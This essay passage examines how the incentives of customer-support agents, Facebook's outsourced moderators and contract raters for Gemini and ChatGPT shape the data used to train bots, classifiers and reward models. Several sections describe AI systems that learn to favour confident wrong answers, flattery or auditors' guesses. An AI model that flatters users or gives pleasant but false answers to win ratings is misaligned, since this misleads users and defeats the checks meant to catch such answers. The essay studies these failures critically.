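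In one experiment, the team used an earlier scoring formula to train two versions of the bot that differed only in which of the agents' claims counted towards coverage. When all claims counted, 39% of the bot's answers contained an unsupported statement or a similar fault, compared with 33% when only verified claims counted. This suggests that the bot learned the flaw in the agents' replies, though with about 400 answers from each version, the gap is only just larger than chance would easily produce. The other cases lack a second model trained without the suspect material. The version that counted only verified claims also addressed the customer's need slightly less often (68% against 73%), so the unverifiable claims had carried some useful content.

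Sounding like an agent did not make the bot more useful. Stoianov and colleagues trained another version to match templates of agents' answers. Excluding ties, it won 74% of comparisons on how well it followed such templates, but in live use it closed 79% of conversations without human help, compared with 84% for the version T-Tech eventually chose.

Judging a bot by how many conversations it closes without a human has the same weakness as judging an agent by short calls, because customers who give up also close the conversation. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge this and also tracked repeat contact. In an eight-day randomized test against T-Tech's older scripted bot, the new bot raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63% to 81%. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34% to 29%, when it should have risen if the new bot had merely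 been sending people away.

Reviewers also found at least one error in 9% of the new bot's conversations, compared with 26% of the old one's. These are improvements for customers, although some who did not return may have lost patience. The new system also included new documents and tools, so the agents' replies account for only part of the improvement. The test did not compare the new bot with the agents it learned from, who remain available for requests that it hands over.

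## Facebook's outsourced moderators and the classifiers trained on their decisions

Facebook judged its moderators, the people who decide whether a post breaks its rules, mainly by whether a second person agreed with them. It did so because it had no check as simple as the one in customer support, where people with unsolved problems often contact the company again and the company can count how often this happens. In 2019 about 15,000 people moderated posts for Facebook, most of them working for vendors. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, used their decisions to train classifiers, and by 2024 its software was removing most forbidden posts before any user reported them.

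### How Facebook scored a moderator

Newton (2019) gives the most detailed account in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor with about 1,000 moderators in Phoenix, Arizona. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Miguel, judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had to decide whether a post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. If he rightly removed a post but chose the wrong reason, it still counted as an error.

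Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions for review. An auditor, who also worked for Cognizant and earned $1 an hour more than he did, judged those posts again, and Facebook's own staff rechecked some of the auditor's decisions. Miguel's "accuracy" was the share of his sampled decisions that were upheld. Facebook's target was 95%, and the Phoenix site averaged about 92%. Moderators who scored below 95% could lose their jobs.

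Other sites had a stricter target. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, gives 98% as Facebook's general goal. Two former moderators in Dublin told Barrett that their employer, the vendor CPL, had let them go because their scores slipped to the mid-90s. One of them, Chris Gray, said in VICE News' *Facebook Is Forcing Its Moderators to Log Every Second of Their Days* that the target allowed four or five mistakes a month. This implies that auditors checked 200 to 250 of his decisions each month, about as many as in Phoenix.

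With so few audited posts, a score depends a lot on luck. Suppose a moderator would agree with the auditor on 97% of all posts, and the auditor checks 55 a week. Three errors bring the weekly score below 95%, and the auditor will find at least three in about 23% of weeks. A score averaged over a month would be steadier, but even a good moderator had reason to worry about every doubtful post.

Facebook said that its moderators were under less pressure than critics thought. Silver, its vice president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that moderators had no quota of posts to review and should take the time they needed. She added that Facebook audited a sample of their decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors too. Later that year, Facebook (2018) said that moderators' pay did not depend on how many posts they reviewed.

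The moderators' accounts only partly contradict this. Miguel had no quota either, but his managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. At CPL, team leaders set daily "game plans", and Gray remembered an average handling time of 30 to 60 seconds per post. His colleague Valera Zaicev said that his target rose from between 60 and 80 posts a day to 350 when he moved from Facebook's own building to one run by CPL. Facebook told Barrett that vendors did not enforce quotas, but also that it left daily management to them. In its replies about quotas, Facebook also did not address the accuracy score, which moderators said could make them lose their jobs.

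According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group found the company's audits well designed, "if executed as described". Most of the moderators' complaints were about how the audits were carried out.

### Changing rules and disputed points

Moderators in Phoenix consulted Facebook's public guidelines, a longer internal version, a 15,000-word commentary called "Known Questions", their colleagues, and near-daily posts on Facebook's internal social network. That network ranked posts by engagement, so old instructions could appear above new ones. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video, then a few hours later to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever post they saw. Six current and former employees told Newton that outdated posts had caused them to make mistakes.

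When Facebook's rules did not cover a case, Cognizant sometimes invented a rule, apparently because its managers feared that too many questions would annoy Facebook. Three former moderators recalled a team leader deciding that images of erotic choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A decision under that rule would look the same in the records as a decision under one of Facebook's own.

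Moderators could challenge an error marked against them, and they called this "getting the point back". In Dublin they had 48 hours and one attempt, and the appeal went to the auditor who had marked them down. These auditors were moderators with above-average scores. VICE News saw messages in which one of them could not say definitively whether a post telling someone to "probably kill yourself" should stay online. Gray lost a point for removing a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest. He thought it showed a violent death, but the auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, and the picture went back up.

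Clifford Jeudy, who worked at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, estimated that he got about two-thirds of his errors overturned. If his experience was typical, a moderator's score depended heavily on how willing they were to argue.

Some of these arguments frightened the auditors. A Phoenix auditor, identified as Randy, told Newton that moderators confronted him in the car park five or six times in a year and threatened to beat him up. Fired employees also threatened to come back and hurt their former colleagues. Randy started carrying a concealed gun to work. In Tampa, a former police officer who worked as a moderator described disputes that occasionally ended in fist fights. Cognizant said it investigated such complaints and that bringing a gun to work broke its rules. An auditor in Randy's position had a reason to give points back even when the moderator was wrong, though Randy did not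 say he ever did.

### Predicting the auditor

Suppose a moderator thinks the rules permit a joke about a nationality but believes there is a 70% chance that an auditor would remove it. Removing the joke then has a 70% chance of matching the auditor's decision, and leaving it up has a 30% chance. Removal is the safer choice whenever the auditor is more than 50% likely to remove a post, whatever the moderator's own reading of the rules.

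Such posts can affect a moderator's score even if they are rare. If 40 of a moderator's 1,500 weekly posts are like this one, an audit of 55 posts will include about 1.5 of them on average. A moderator who follows their own reading and leaves them all up can expect one error a week from these posts, compared with 0.4 for one who removes them all. Since a moderator can make only two errors in 55 without falling below 95, that one error would use up half the week's allowance, even though these posts make up fewer than 3% of the total.

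The rule about reasons can instead push moderators to leave posts up. A moderator who removes the joke must also pick the reason the auditor would pick. If the chance of doing so is r, removal succeeds with probability q × r. At q = 70%, leaving the joke up becomes safer once r drops below 43%. A post that might count as hate speech, bullying or a threat could stay online because the moderator cannot guess which reason the auditor would choose from a long menu.

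Appeals give the moderator's own reading some weight again. A moderator who leaves the joke up and wins two-thirds of the resulting appeals ends up with an error 23% of the time, compared with 30% for one who removes it and never appeals. But appeals take time, and Cognizant had recently made them harder by requiring a policy specialist to approve each one first.

It is unclear how often moderators overrode their own reading of a post. Miguel found the sentence "Autistic people should be sterilized" offensive, but he left it up because the written policy did not protect autism in the way it protected race and gender. He was following a rule and did not need to guess what the auditor would decide. He also objected that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the score would count the decision as correct. "This number is fake," he said. That slightly overstates the problem,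 because Facebook's staff rechecked some audits and might have caught the mistake.

### Why a platform wants agreement

Facebook had good reasons to want moderators to agree. Silver wrote that two people reviewing the same post should, in theory, always make the same decision, and that Facebook wanted to keep personal views out of the process. Users can read the public rules, but they cannot find out what a particular moderator thinks. If thousands of moderators followed their own opinions, whether a post stayed up would depend on who reviewed it.

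Newton's reporting from Phoenix strengthens this case. One auditor there promoted the idea that the Earth is flat. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, some moderators began to believe the conspiracy theories they were supposed to be reviewing. Randy came to think that 9/11 was not a terrorist attack. Few users would want these people to moderate based on their own beliefs.

The moderator in the example may also be wrong about the joke. If auditors know the rules better, a 70% chance that they would remove it is decent evidence that the rules forbid it, so deferring to them is sensible. But Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics, thought auditors often lacked this advantage. He said that they came from other countries and spoke other languages, and that CPL's supervisors did not know the region's slurs or terrorist groups. When an auditor doesn't recognize a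 slur, a moderator who does can lose a point for removing it.

Deference to auditors can also keep the company from noticing bad rules. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* explains that Meta uses audits partly to find gaps in its policies. Disagreement between a moderator and an auditor is a useful sign of such a gap, but a moderator who expects to disagree can avoid being marked wrong by making the decision they think the auditor would make.

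### How a decision becomes a label

Meta openly says that it trains on moderators' work, whereas dating companies are only suspected of training on their operators' chats. In *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024), Meta writes, "Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology." In Dublin, moderators who deleted a post also had to tag it with categories and subcategories, and these tags went back into Facebook's algorithms.

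Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a moderator. A new model has low confidence about many posts, so moderators make the final decisions and the model learns from those decisions.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how posts reached moderators at Facebook. It presents a program, also called QUEST, that simulates the company's review system so that managers can test a change before making it. Each review task, or "job", starts when a user reports a post or a classifier flags it. The review system places the job in a queue with others of the same language, region and suspected violation. It then ranks the queue by a formula, which might multiply the number of people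 likely to see the post by a weight for sensitive topics such as elections or health.

Facebook also sent moderators a sample of what its classifiers had detected so they could check whether the classifiers were right. In the QUEST team's case study, the choice of posts depended on the type of content, how many people had seen it, and whether the classifier's violation score was below a threshold. Checking more posts reduced the share that the system misjudged, but it took more of the moderators' time, which Facebook had to divide between enforcing the rules and labelling posts for training.

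As a result, many of the labels come from doubtful posts. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of possible bullying, which the software may not be able to classify confidently because the meaning depends on the relationship between two people. A moderator and an auditor will almost always agree about an obvious beheading video, but they will often disagree about doubtful posts, and a classifier can't learn the boundary between allowed and banned posts without those labels.

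A classifier can also become overconfident when moderators predict the auditor's decision instead of recording their own. Suppose 100 moderators each see a joke like the one above. Sixty think the rules permit it and 40 think they forbid it, but all of them think there is a 70% chance that an auditor would remove it. If they all choose the auditor's more likely decision, the records contain 100 removals, although auditors would have removed only about 70 of the jokes. A classifier trained on these records will score such jokes as almost certain to break the rules, and if Facebook automatically deletes anything that scores above 95%, no human will see the next one. If the moderators had recorded their own readings, the score would have been about 40% and a person would have reviewed the joke.

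In reality, moderators would make different guesses about the auditor, so their labels would vary more than this. Facebook could also have used the audited decisions to correct its training data, but auditors checked fewer than 4% of Miguel's decisions. Facebook could test for the problem by having some moderators label a batch of doubtful posts that did not count towards their scores, then comparing a classifier trained on those labels with the usual one.

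QUEST also helps explain why managers cared about speed even without quotas. In one simulated example, moderators had 1,660 hours available for 1,601 hours of work, and posts waited about three minutes on average. Moving one more queue to a site in Texas raised the work to 1,653 hours and the average wait to 22 minutes. That was 3% more work, equivalent to spending one more second on a 30-second post. When nearly all of the moderators' time is in use, a little more care with each post can cause long delays, and the system had agreed limits on how long posts could wait. Zaicev thought moderators under this kind of pressure left up material that should perhaps have come down.

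### Weighing one moderator against another

Facebook built a system called CLARA to correct for moderators' mistakes. In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) say that these mistakes often come from fatigue or pressure. CLARA estimates how reliable each moderator is and weights their votes accordingly, rather than counting them equally as a majority vote would.

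It does this with a confusion matrix for each moderator, a table of how often that person gives each label to posts of each true type. Suppose half the posts in a queue break the rules. Ana removes 90% of the forbidden posts and 5% of the permitted ones. Ben removes 95% of the forbidden posts and 40% of the permitted ones. If Ana would leave a post up and Ben would remove it, a simple vote is tied. Using their records (and assuming that they make their mistakes independently), the chance that the post breaks the rules is

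(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 20%

Ben removes so many permitted posts that his vote to remove this one counts for little. If 20% is too uncertain, CLARA sends the post for another review. When Facebook used it, this approach needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

But CLARA isn't given the true labels, so it has to estimate them, along with each moderator's reliability, from moderators' decisions and classifiers' scores. This works well when moderators make different mistakes. If most of them remove a certain kind of joke because they expect auditors to, CLARA will probably label the joke a violation and rate a moderator who leaves it up as unreliable. Chorus's workers could similarly earn points by voting for whatever they expected the others to accept.

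CLARA also treats a classifier's score as another reviewer's opinion. A classifier trained on moderators' earlier decisions may share their habits, and counting its score would then make those habits look better supported than they are. According to the abstract of *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), Facebook also used the system to measure moderators' performance, and the team found its assessments accurate. That accuracy is plausible for mistakes caused by individual carelessness, but less so for mistakes that moderators share.

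### How labels depend on who gives them

Facebook wanted to keep moderators' opinions out of their decisions, but it chose moderators partly by background. Silver said it preferred Spanish speakers from Mexico over those from Spain to review posts from Mexico, because a local is more likely to know what a word means there. A Facebook manager gave Newton a similar reason for hiring Americans to review American slang.

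When few moderators have the right background, a classifier can have almost nothing to learn from. According to Barrett, Facebook had at most a few Burmese-speaking moderators during the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. It later arranged for the hiring of more than 100 and invested in classifiers for Burmese hate speech.

Experience also affects what people call hateful. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) cites a 2016 study by Waseem in which amateur labellers were more likely than experts to mark items as hate speech. A classifier trained on the amateurs' labels would presumably be stricter. Waseem saw the difference as a loss of quality, but that depends on whose standard the platform wants, since amateurs may judge more like ordinary users even though experts may know the definition better.

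Foo and Khoo, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, built a classifier for Singlish, a local form of English. They noted that tools made elsewhere may miss words such as "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the name of a trade agreement. They had language models, rather than hired people, label 138,000 comments from local forums, using definitions and examples of Singlish slang.

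They first compared four models on 200 difficult texts that their own team had labelled, and the results show how much the choice of labeller matters. Llama 2 labelled nearly every text unsafe, and only 73% of the texts it flagged were unsafe, compared with 97% for Claude 2.0. A classifier trained on Llama 2's labels would have learned to label almost everything unsafe. The team dropped Llama 2 and trained its main classifier on the 72% of comments where the other three models agreed.

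The finished classifier beat widely used moderation tools by 14% on Singlish comments. But the test comments came from the same dataset as the training comments, so the same three models had labelled both. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the classifier having learned how those models labelled comments, much as Miguel's accuracy depended on his auditor's habits. Local knowledge probably still helped, since the other tools had no training on Singlish.

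None of this evidence shows whether or how moderators' beliefs affected Facebook's classifiers. Some moderators in Phoenix believed conspiracy theories, which is a reason to suspect an effect, but Newton did not compare their decisions with those of sceptics. Facebook could have made that comparison, because its records identified who made each decision.

### What users wanted

For many years users largely decided what moderators looked at. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) says that Facebook's review system originally relied on people to report posts they thought inappropriate. By 2024 Meta had moved away from this, explaining that moderators had spent too much time on harmless reported posts and that many of the resulting decisions "weren't that useful" for improving its technology. The new approach probably catches more serious harm, but gives users less influence over which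 posts become training data.

Users sometimes report posts that they don't think break the rules. Brad, a policy manager in Phoenix who spoke to Newton with his boss beside him, said that people often report photos just because they don't want to see them. The moderator correctly marks such a photo as permitted, and a classifier trained on that decision learns to leave similar photos up. The person who reported the photo and the person who posted it are both end users, but the poster usually wants it to stay up, so no single decision can satisfy both.

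Appeals are a better sign of mistakes, but they usually concern whether the company applied its rules correctly and reveal less about whether users like the rules. An exception came in 2016, when Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack. After a public outcry, Facebook restored it and made an allowance for newsworthy posts. A week earlier, an auditor might well have marked a moderator's decision to remove the photograph as correct.

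Even by its own standards, the company makes far more mistakes than a 98% score would suggest. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that moderators made the wrong decision more than one time in ten, which Barrett calculated could mean 300,000 mistakes a day. More recent company figures, summarized in Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes*, indicated that roughly one removal in ten was wrong, with at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook in one quarter. Some errors are unavoidable at such high volumes. The Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Facebook created to review its decisions, noted that Meta was once making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes.

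The same summary gives an unusually direct sign that working practices affect labels. Meta's estimates of how much nudity and graphic violence people saw had gone up, and the company attributed this to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected measurement. If decisions made under the new practices also train classifiers, the classifiers' standards could change too.

The advisory group that praised Facebook's audits also recommended giving users more ways to influence the company's policies. For example, Facebook could show a random group of users the doubtful posts that moderators judge and ask whether each should stay up. Comparing their answers with moderators' decisions and the written policy would show whether users were unhappy because of the scoring system or the policy. The answers would not have to decide the rules, since a majority may want to silence a minority.

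### Moderators and their replacements in 2026

Accuracy scores still determine some moderators' pay. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) draws on a survey and confidential interviews with workers at outsourcing firms in Kenya. The firms typically record tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time, and use the results to set shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. Workers also described being "on the bench", waiting months without pay in case the firm called them back.

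One of them, Aman, comes from the Tigray region of Ethiopia and reviewed posts about the war there. He said that the system began flagging very ambiguous posts, where reporting on the war could look like hate speech, and that this affected moderators' scores and bonuses. He probably understood these posts better than most people could. But the scoring doesn't seem to have accounted for how difficult each post was, so he lost money when he was given the hardest cases.

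Vivian, who worked for a large American outsourcing firm in Nairobi, said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect her bonus and her job. A moderator in her position has a reason to make the decision she expects from the software. If the platform then trains its software on her decisions, they may repeat the software's errors instead of correcting them. AlgorithmWatch does not name the firm's clients or say whether they trained software on such decisions, so this is a risk, not a documented case.

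Meta is replacing much of this work with AI. Software was already doing half of the company's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the work for certain formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). In May, Meta had announced 8,000 job cuts, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms (APC, *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*).

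One argument for shifting moderation to software is that it would spare people the psychological harm of watching violent material. Gray and several other former moderators say that they have post-traumatic stress disorder from the work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes a commentator who makes this argument, but replies that both human and automated moderation have serious problems at Meta's size.

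Meta also says that AI moderates better than people do. *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, reports that Meta's systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also reports that the systems cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. The impersonation result is better evidence of what users wanted, because it is based on their own complaints.

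In November, employees told The Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and users found it harder to get wrong decisions fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

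Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose 80% of human moderators' mistakes are on posts in English, and AI makes 25% fewer of those mistakes. Even if AI made 35% more mistakes on all other posts, the total would still fall by 13%. Meta says that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but that figure does not measure how well they perform in each language. Error rates by language would help resolve the disagreement.

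It also matters what counts as a mistake. Before using a new system, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, who probably make fewer careless errors than a tired moderator with 30 seconds per post. But if these reviewers learned the job under the old scores, they may also be the best at predicting what an auditor would decide. An AI system that matches them would then do well on Meta's test because it, too, predicts auditors' decisions.

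## Contract raters for Gemini and ChatGPT

Raters judge what a chatbot writes, unlike moderators, who judge what people post. Google and OpenAI hire thousands of raters through vendors to help improve Gemini and ChatGPT, although Google denies that the ratings affect its models directly. These raters mostly earn an hourly wage, so they have less to gain from rushing than the dating sites' chat operators, who earned a few cents per message, though they still face timers, productivity reviews and layoffs. Reporters have documented these conditions well, but it is much less clear whether the conditions have changed either chatbot. The best evidence that raters' limitations can affect a model comes from experiments on other systems.

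### Ten minutes per task

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic. This vendor, owned by Hitachi, supplies raters for Gemini and for AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, joined in 2024 expecting to write, but her job was to rate and moderate what Google's AI produced. She had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each.

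Another rater said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 after six months. She still had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and she began to question the quality of her work. A third rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity. Her team leaders soon asked why she had spent an hour on one task, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

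GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour, and its "super raters", many of them former teachers or people with advanced degrees, started at about $21. Workers who came through staffing agencies earned around two-thirds of what their colleagues did, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, workers on a fixed wage can divide their effort sensibly between speed and care. But these raters are timed and can lose their jobs for being slow, so they still have an incentive to hurry. GlobalLogic cut staff throughout 2025, and Sawyer said people learned they had been laid off when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning.

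Raters elsewhere in the United States describe similar conditions. The union AWU-CWA and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found that their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time for their tasks felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the true share could be lower.

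A short deadline can do worse than add random mistakes. Imagine a rater comparing two answers of 500 words each. Between them they make 20 claims, one of which is false. Reading both answers takes four minutes, and checking a claim takes a minute and a half. A rater who finds the false claim picks the other answer. A rater who misses it picks the answer with the false claim 70% of the time, because that answer sounds more confident. (Only the deadlines and the length of the answers come from Bansal's interviews.)

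| Time allowed | Claims checked | Chance that the rater picks the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17 of 20 | 90% | 2.1 points |
| 15 minutes | 7 of 20 | 55% | 0.2 points |
| 10 minutes | 4 of 20 | 44% | −0.2 points |

When raters have ten minutes, the reward model gives the false answer the higher score. More raters would not help, since they would run out of time too. The result depends on the false answer being more attractive. If the two answers were equally convincing, a rater who missed the error would be guessing, and the correct answer would still score higher at any deadline that left time to check something.

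### Questions outside a rater's knowledge

Google has at times told raters to check answers only lightly. In 2023, workers at the vendors Appen and Accenture were rating answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, for as little as $14 an hour and sometimes with only three minutes per task. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, quotes guidelines that told them to grade some answers from their "current knowledge or quick web search" and said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example from the training documents, contractors had to decide whether Bard's advice on the dose of Lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, was helpful and true.

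A quick impression is a reasonable way to judge whether an answer is clear or polite, but a poor way to judge a drug dose, because a wrong number can look as plausible as the right one to someone who has never prescribed the drug. In May of that year, an Appen worker warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace of the work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

Until late 2024, raters at GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for instance in coding or mathematics. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes a new rule that barred raters from skipping prompts that needed specialized knowledge. They were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the background. Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied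 that raters review more than content and also give useful feedback on style and format.

There is a decent case for the change. Raters with productivity targets have a reason to skip slow prompts, so letting them skip can leave the hardest prompts with too few ratings. People who aren't physicists can also judge whether an explanation of gravity is readable. And if Google keeps the notes attached to the ratings, it can count the rating as a judgment of style alone. But if somebody later drops the notes and treats the rating as a judgment of the whole answer, a well-organized answer with a wrong equation would beat a plain one with the right equation.

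Raters' accounts suggest that judging style was not always kept separate from judging accuracy. One super rater told Bansal that he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle. He had recently received one on astrophysics and one on mathematics, with instructions to check for accuracy. GlobalLogic had small groups of specialists, including people with doctorates in physics, so the difficulty was partly in getting each question to the right person. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 87% said that they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

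Jackson-Artis had a harder problem because she was also entering information into the model. One day she had to add details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She imagined someone just diagnosed with it searching for the information she was editing. A bad rating is only one of many, but text that a rater writes may reach the user or the training data with nobody else's judgment to balance it.

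### Changing rules and forced agreement

Raters also struggled to work out what Google wanted. One said the guidelines changed too fast for anyone to apply consistently. In April 2025, GlobalLogic sent raters new guidelines that allowed Gemini to repeat hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material if the user had supplied it. Sawyer said the model previously could not use racial slurs at all.

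Google told Bansal that its policies on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added an exception to its rules on prohibited uses for cases where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", such as education or art. Both can be true, since a company can keep its policy for users while changing how raters apply it to the model. But a rater looking at one exchange may lack the context to tell whether a slur is part of a history lesson.

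Such changes to the guidelines can leave the data with a mix of ratings made under the old and new rules. If raters rejected repeated slurs 95% of the time under the old guidelines and 20% of the time under the new ones, a reward model trained on equal numbers of both would learn a rejection rate of about 58%, a standard that nobody chose. The company can avoid this by recording which guidelines applied to each rating and dropping the old ratings. This is harder for rare topics, where it may have few ratings to spare.

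GlobalLogic also gave the same case to several raters and held "consensus meetings" when they disagreed. One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist who studies the people behind AI, told Bansal that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

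How much harm this does depends on which raters tend to win the arguments. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, two raters chosen at random will both prefer A 36% of the time, both prefer B 16% of the time, and disagree 48% of the time. If each side wins half the arguments, A still gets 60% of the final ratings, so the meetings only make the raters look more certain than they are. But if the more forceful raters tend to favour B and B wins three-quarters of the arguments, A's share falls to 48%, and the reward model learns to score B higher even though most raters preferred A.

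Raters of harmful content had less chance to confer. They had to be 97% accurate, but GlobalLogic forbade them to ask one another too many questions, according to Fraizer. This could have had a statistical benefit, because people who don't confer make more independent mistakes, but it also left each rater to guess at a rule that might have changed that month.

In January 2025, union members used GlobalLogic's chat channels to survey their colleagues about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, the company banned the use of those channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, one of the union organizers, sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi and lost his job soon afterwards. When the workload of Michael Bailey's team went up, Bailey, another super rater, remarked that it would be nice to have their laid-off colleagues back. GlobalLogic later fired him after he sent other union members a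 recording of his disciplinary meeting. Raters who saw this had a reason to keep quiet about deadlines that were too short, so Google may not have heard about all the bad ratings its raters knew of.

GlobalLogic declined both reporters' requests for comment. Google told Fraizer that the raters worked for Hitachi, and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions. That may be right under employment law, but conditions at the vendor still affect the quality of the ratings Google gets.

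### What Google does with the ratings

Google gave Bansal almost the same answer that McNamara had given in 2024. It said that it combines ratings with many other measures of how well its systems work, and that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, Google does not train a reward model on them, and the example with the ten-minute deadline, as it stands, does not apply to Gemini.

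Ratings can still influence a chatbot that never trains on them. If raters prefer one candidate version of Gemini in 53% of comparisons because it sounds more confident, and Google releases that version partly because of those ratings, users get the more confident chatbot. This influence is weaker than a reward model's, because Google would be choosing among a few finished versions, whereas a reward model guides a huge number of small adjustments during training. Google also has other measures that might reveal when a version is confident and wrong.

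Google's answer also covers only ratings. Levario often rewrote the AI's responses and drafted detailed instructions that were used to train Google's products. Companies train models to imitate material like rewritten responses, and what Jackson-Artis entered about chemotherapy may be the same kind of material. The raters' belief that they were training Gemini and Google's statement about ratings could therefore both be correct, because they concern different parts of the same job.

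In May 2024, soon after its launch, AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Google called the questions behind these answers "edge cases" and removed the answers by hand. There is no evidence that hurried raters were to blame. A super rater told Bansal that he and his colleagues were not very surprised, because they had seen a lot of strange output before. If they had been giving such answers low ratings, the fault lay in what happened after they submitted them.

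### How Project Lily describes what a user wants

OpenAI's Project Lily uses real ChatGPT conversations. In September 2026, Cox obtained the project's instruction guides, messages between workers and some of the prompts. Hundreds of contractors choose tasks from a dashboard. For each task, a contractor reads what a ChatGPT user wrote, sometimes a whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT.

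One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also mark answers down for flattery and for describing the chatbot as if it were human. According to Patel (2026), in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Other faults contractors look for are emojis, condescension and "AI-speak".

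The user never sees the summary or the ratings. OpenAI relies on a rater's description of what the user wanted, and the rater then judges the answers by the company's standards.

Even a careful contractor can summarize a request wrongly. A user might write, "My brother hasn't called since Dad's funeral. What do I even say to him?" A contractor could reasonably summarize this as a request for help writing a message, and give the highest rating to an answer with three good drafts. The user may have wanted to talk about the funeral. No later stage would reveal the mistake, because the ratings would match the summary. Some tasks include a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for before. This might help, but it gives the contractor more private information and can suggest an old interest unrelated to the current question.

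Writing the summary down is still better than having raters infer the user's intention silently, as InstructGPT's raters did. A second person can compare the summary with the prompt and catch a misreading, and OpenAI can tell whether two contractors disagreed about the answers or about what the question meant. The scheduling company Clara Labs used the more direct method of asking the user. Contractors can't do that weeks later, though a chatbot can ask during the conversation.

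The company's standards matter even if the summary is perfect. A lonely user may want the chatbot to write "I know what that's like", but an answer containing those words will lose marks because OpenAI has decided that ChatGPT should not pretend to be a person. OpenAI knowingly overrides the user's preference for good reasons. The sentence would be false, and several lawsuits blame people's suicides partly on an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. Using users' own ratings instead would not easily solve the problem, since people often reward flattery. If the chatbot became less warm after Project Lily, the change would reflect OpenAI's instructions rather than contractors' taste or users' wishes.

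Instructions leave less to a contractor's taste only if they are clear, and one reviewer said the rules changed constantly and often contradicted one another. Even with consistent rules, "appropriately warm" leaves a lot to individual judgment. Contractors on the project don't grade accuracy, apart from obvious mistakes, and Patel infers that other teams do. This division of labour makes sense if OpenAI combines the results, because contractors who don't have to check facts can pay more attention to tone. But if the style ratings had too much weight, ChatGPT would learn to favour pleasant wrong answers over awkward right ones.

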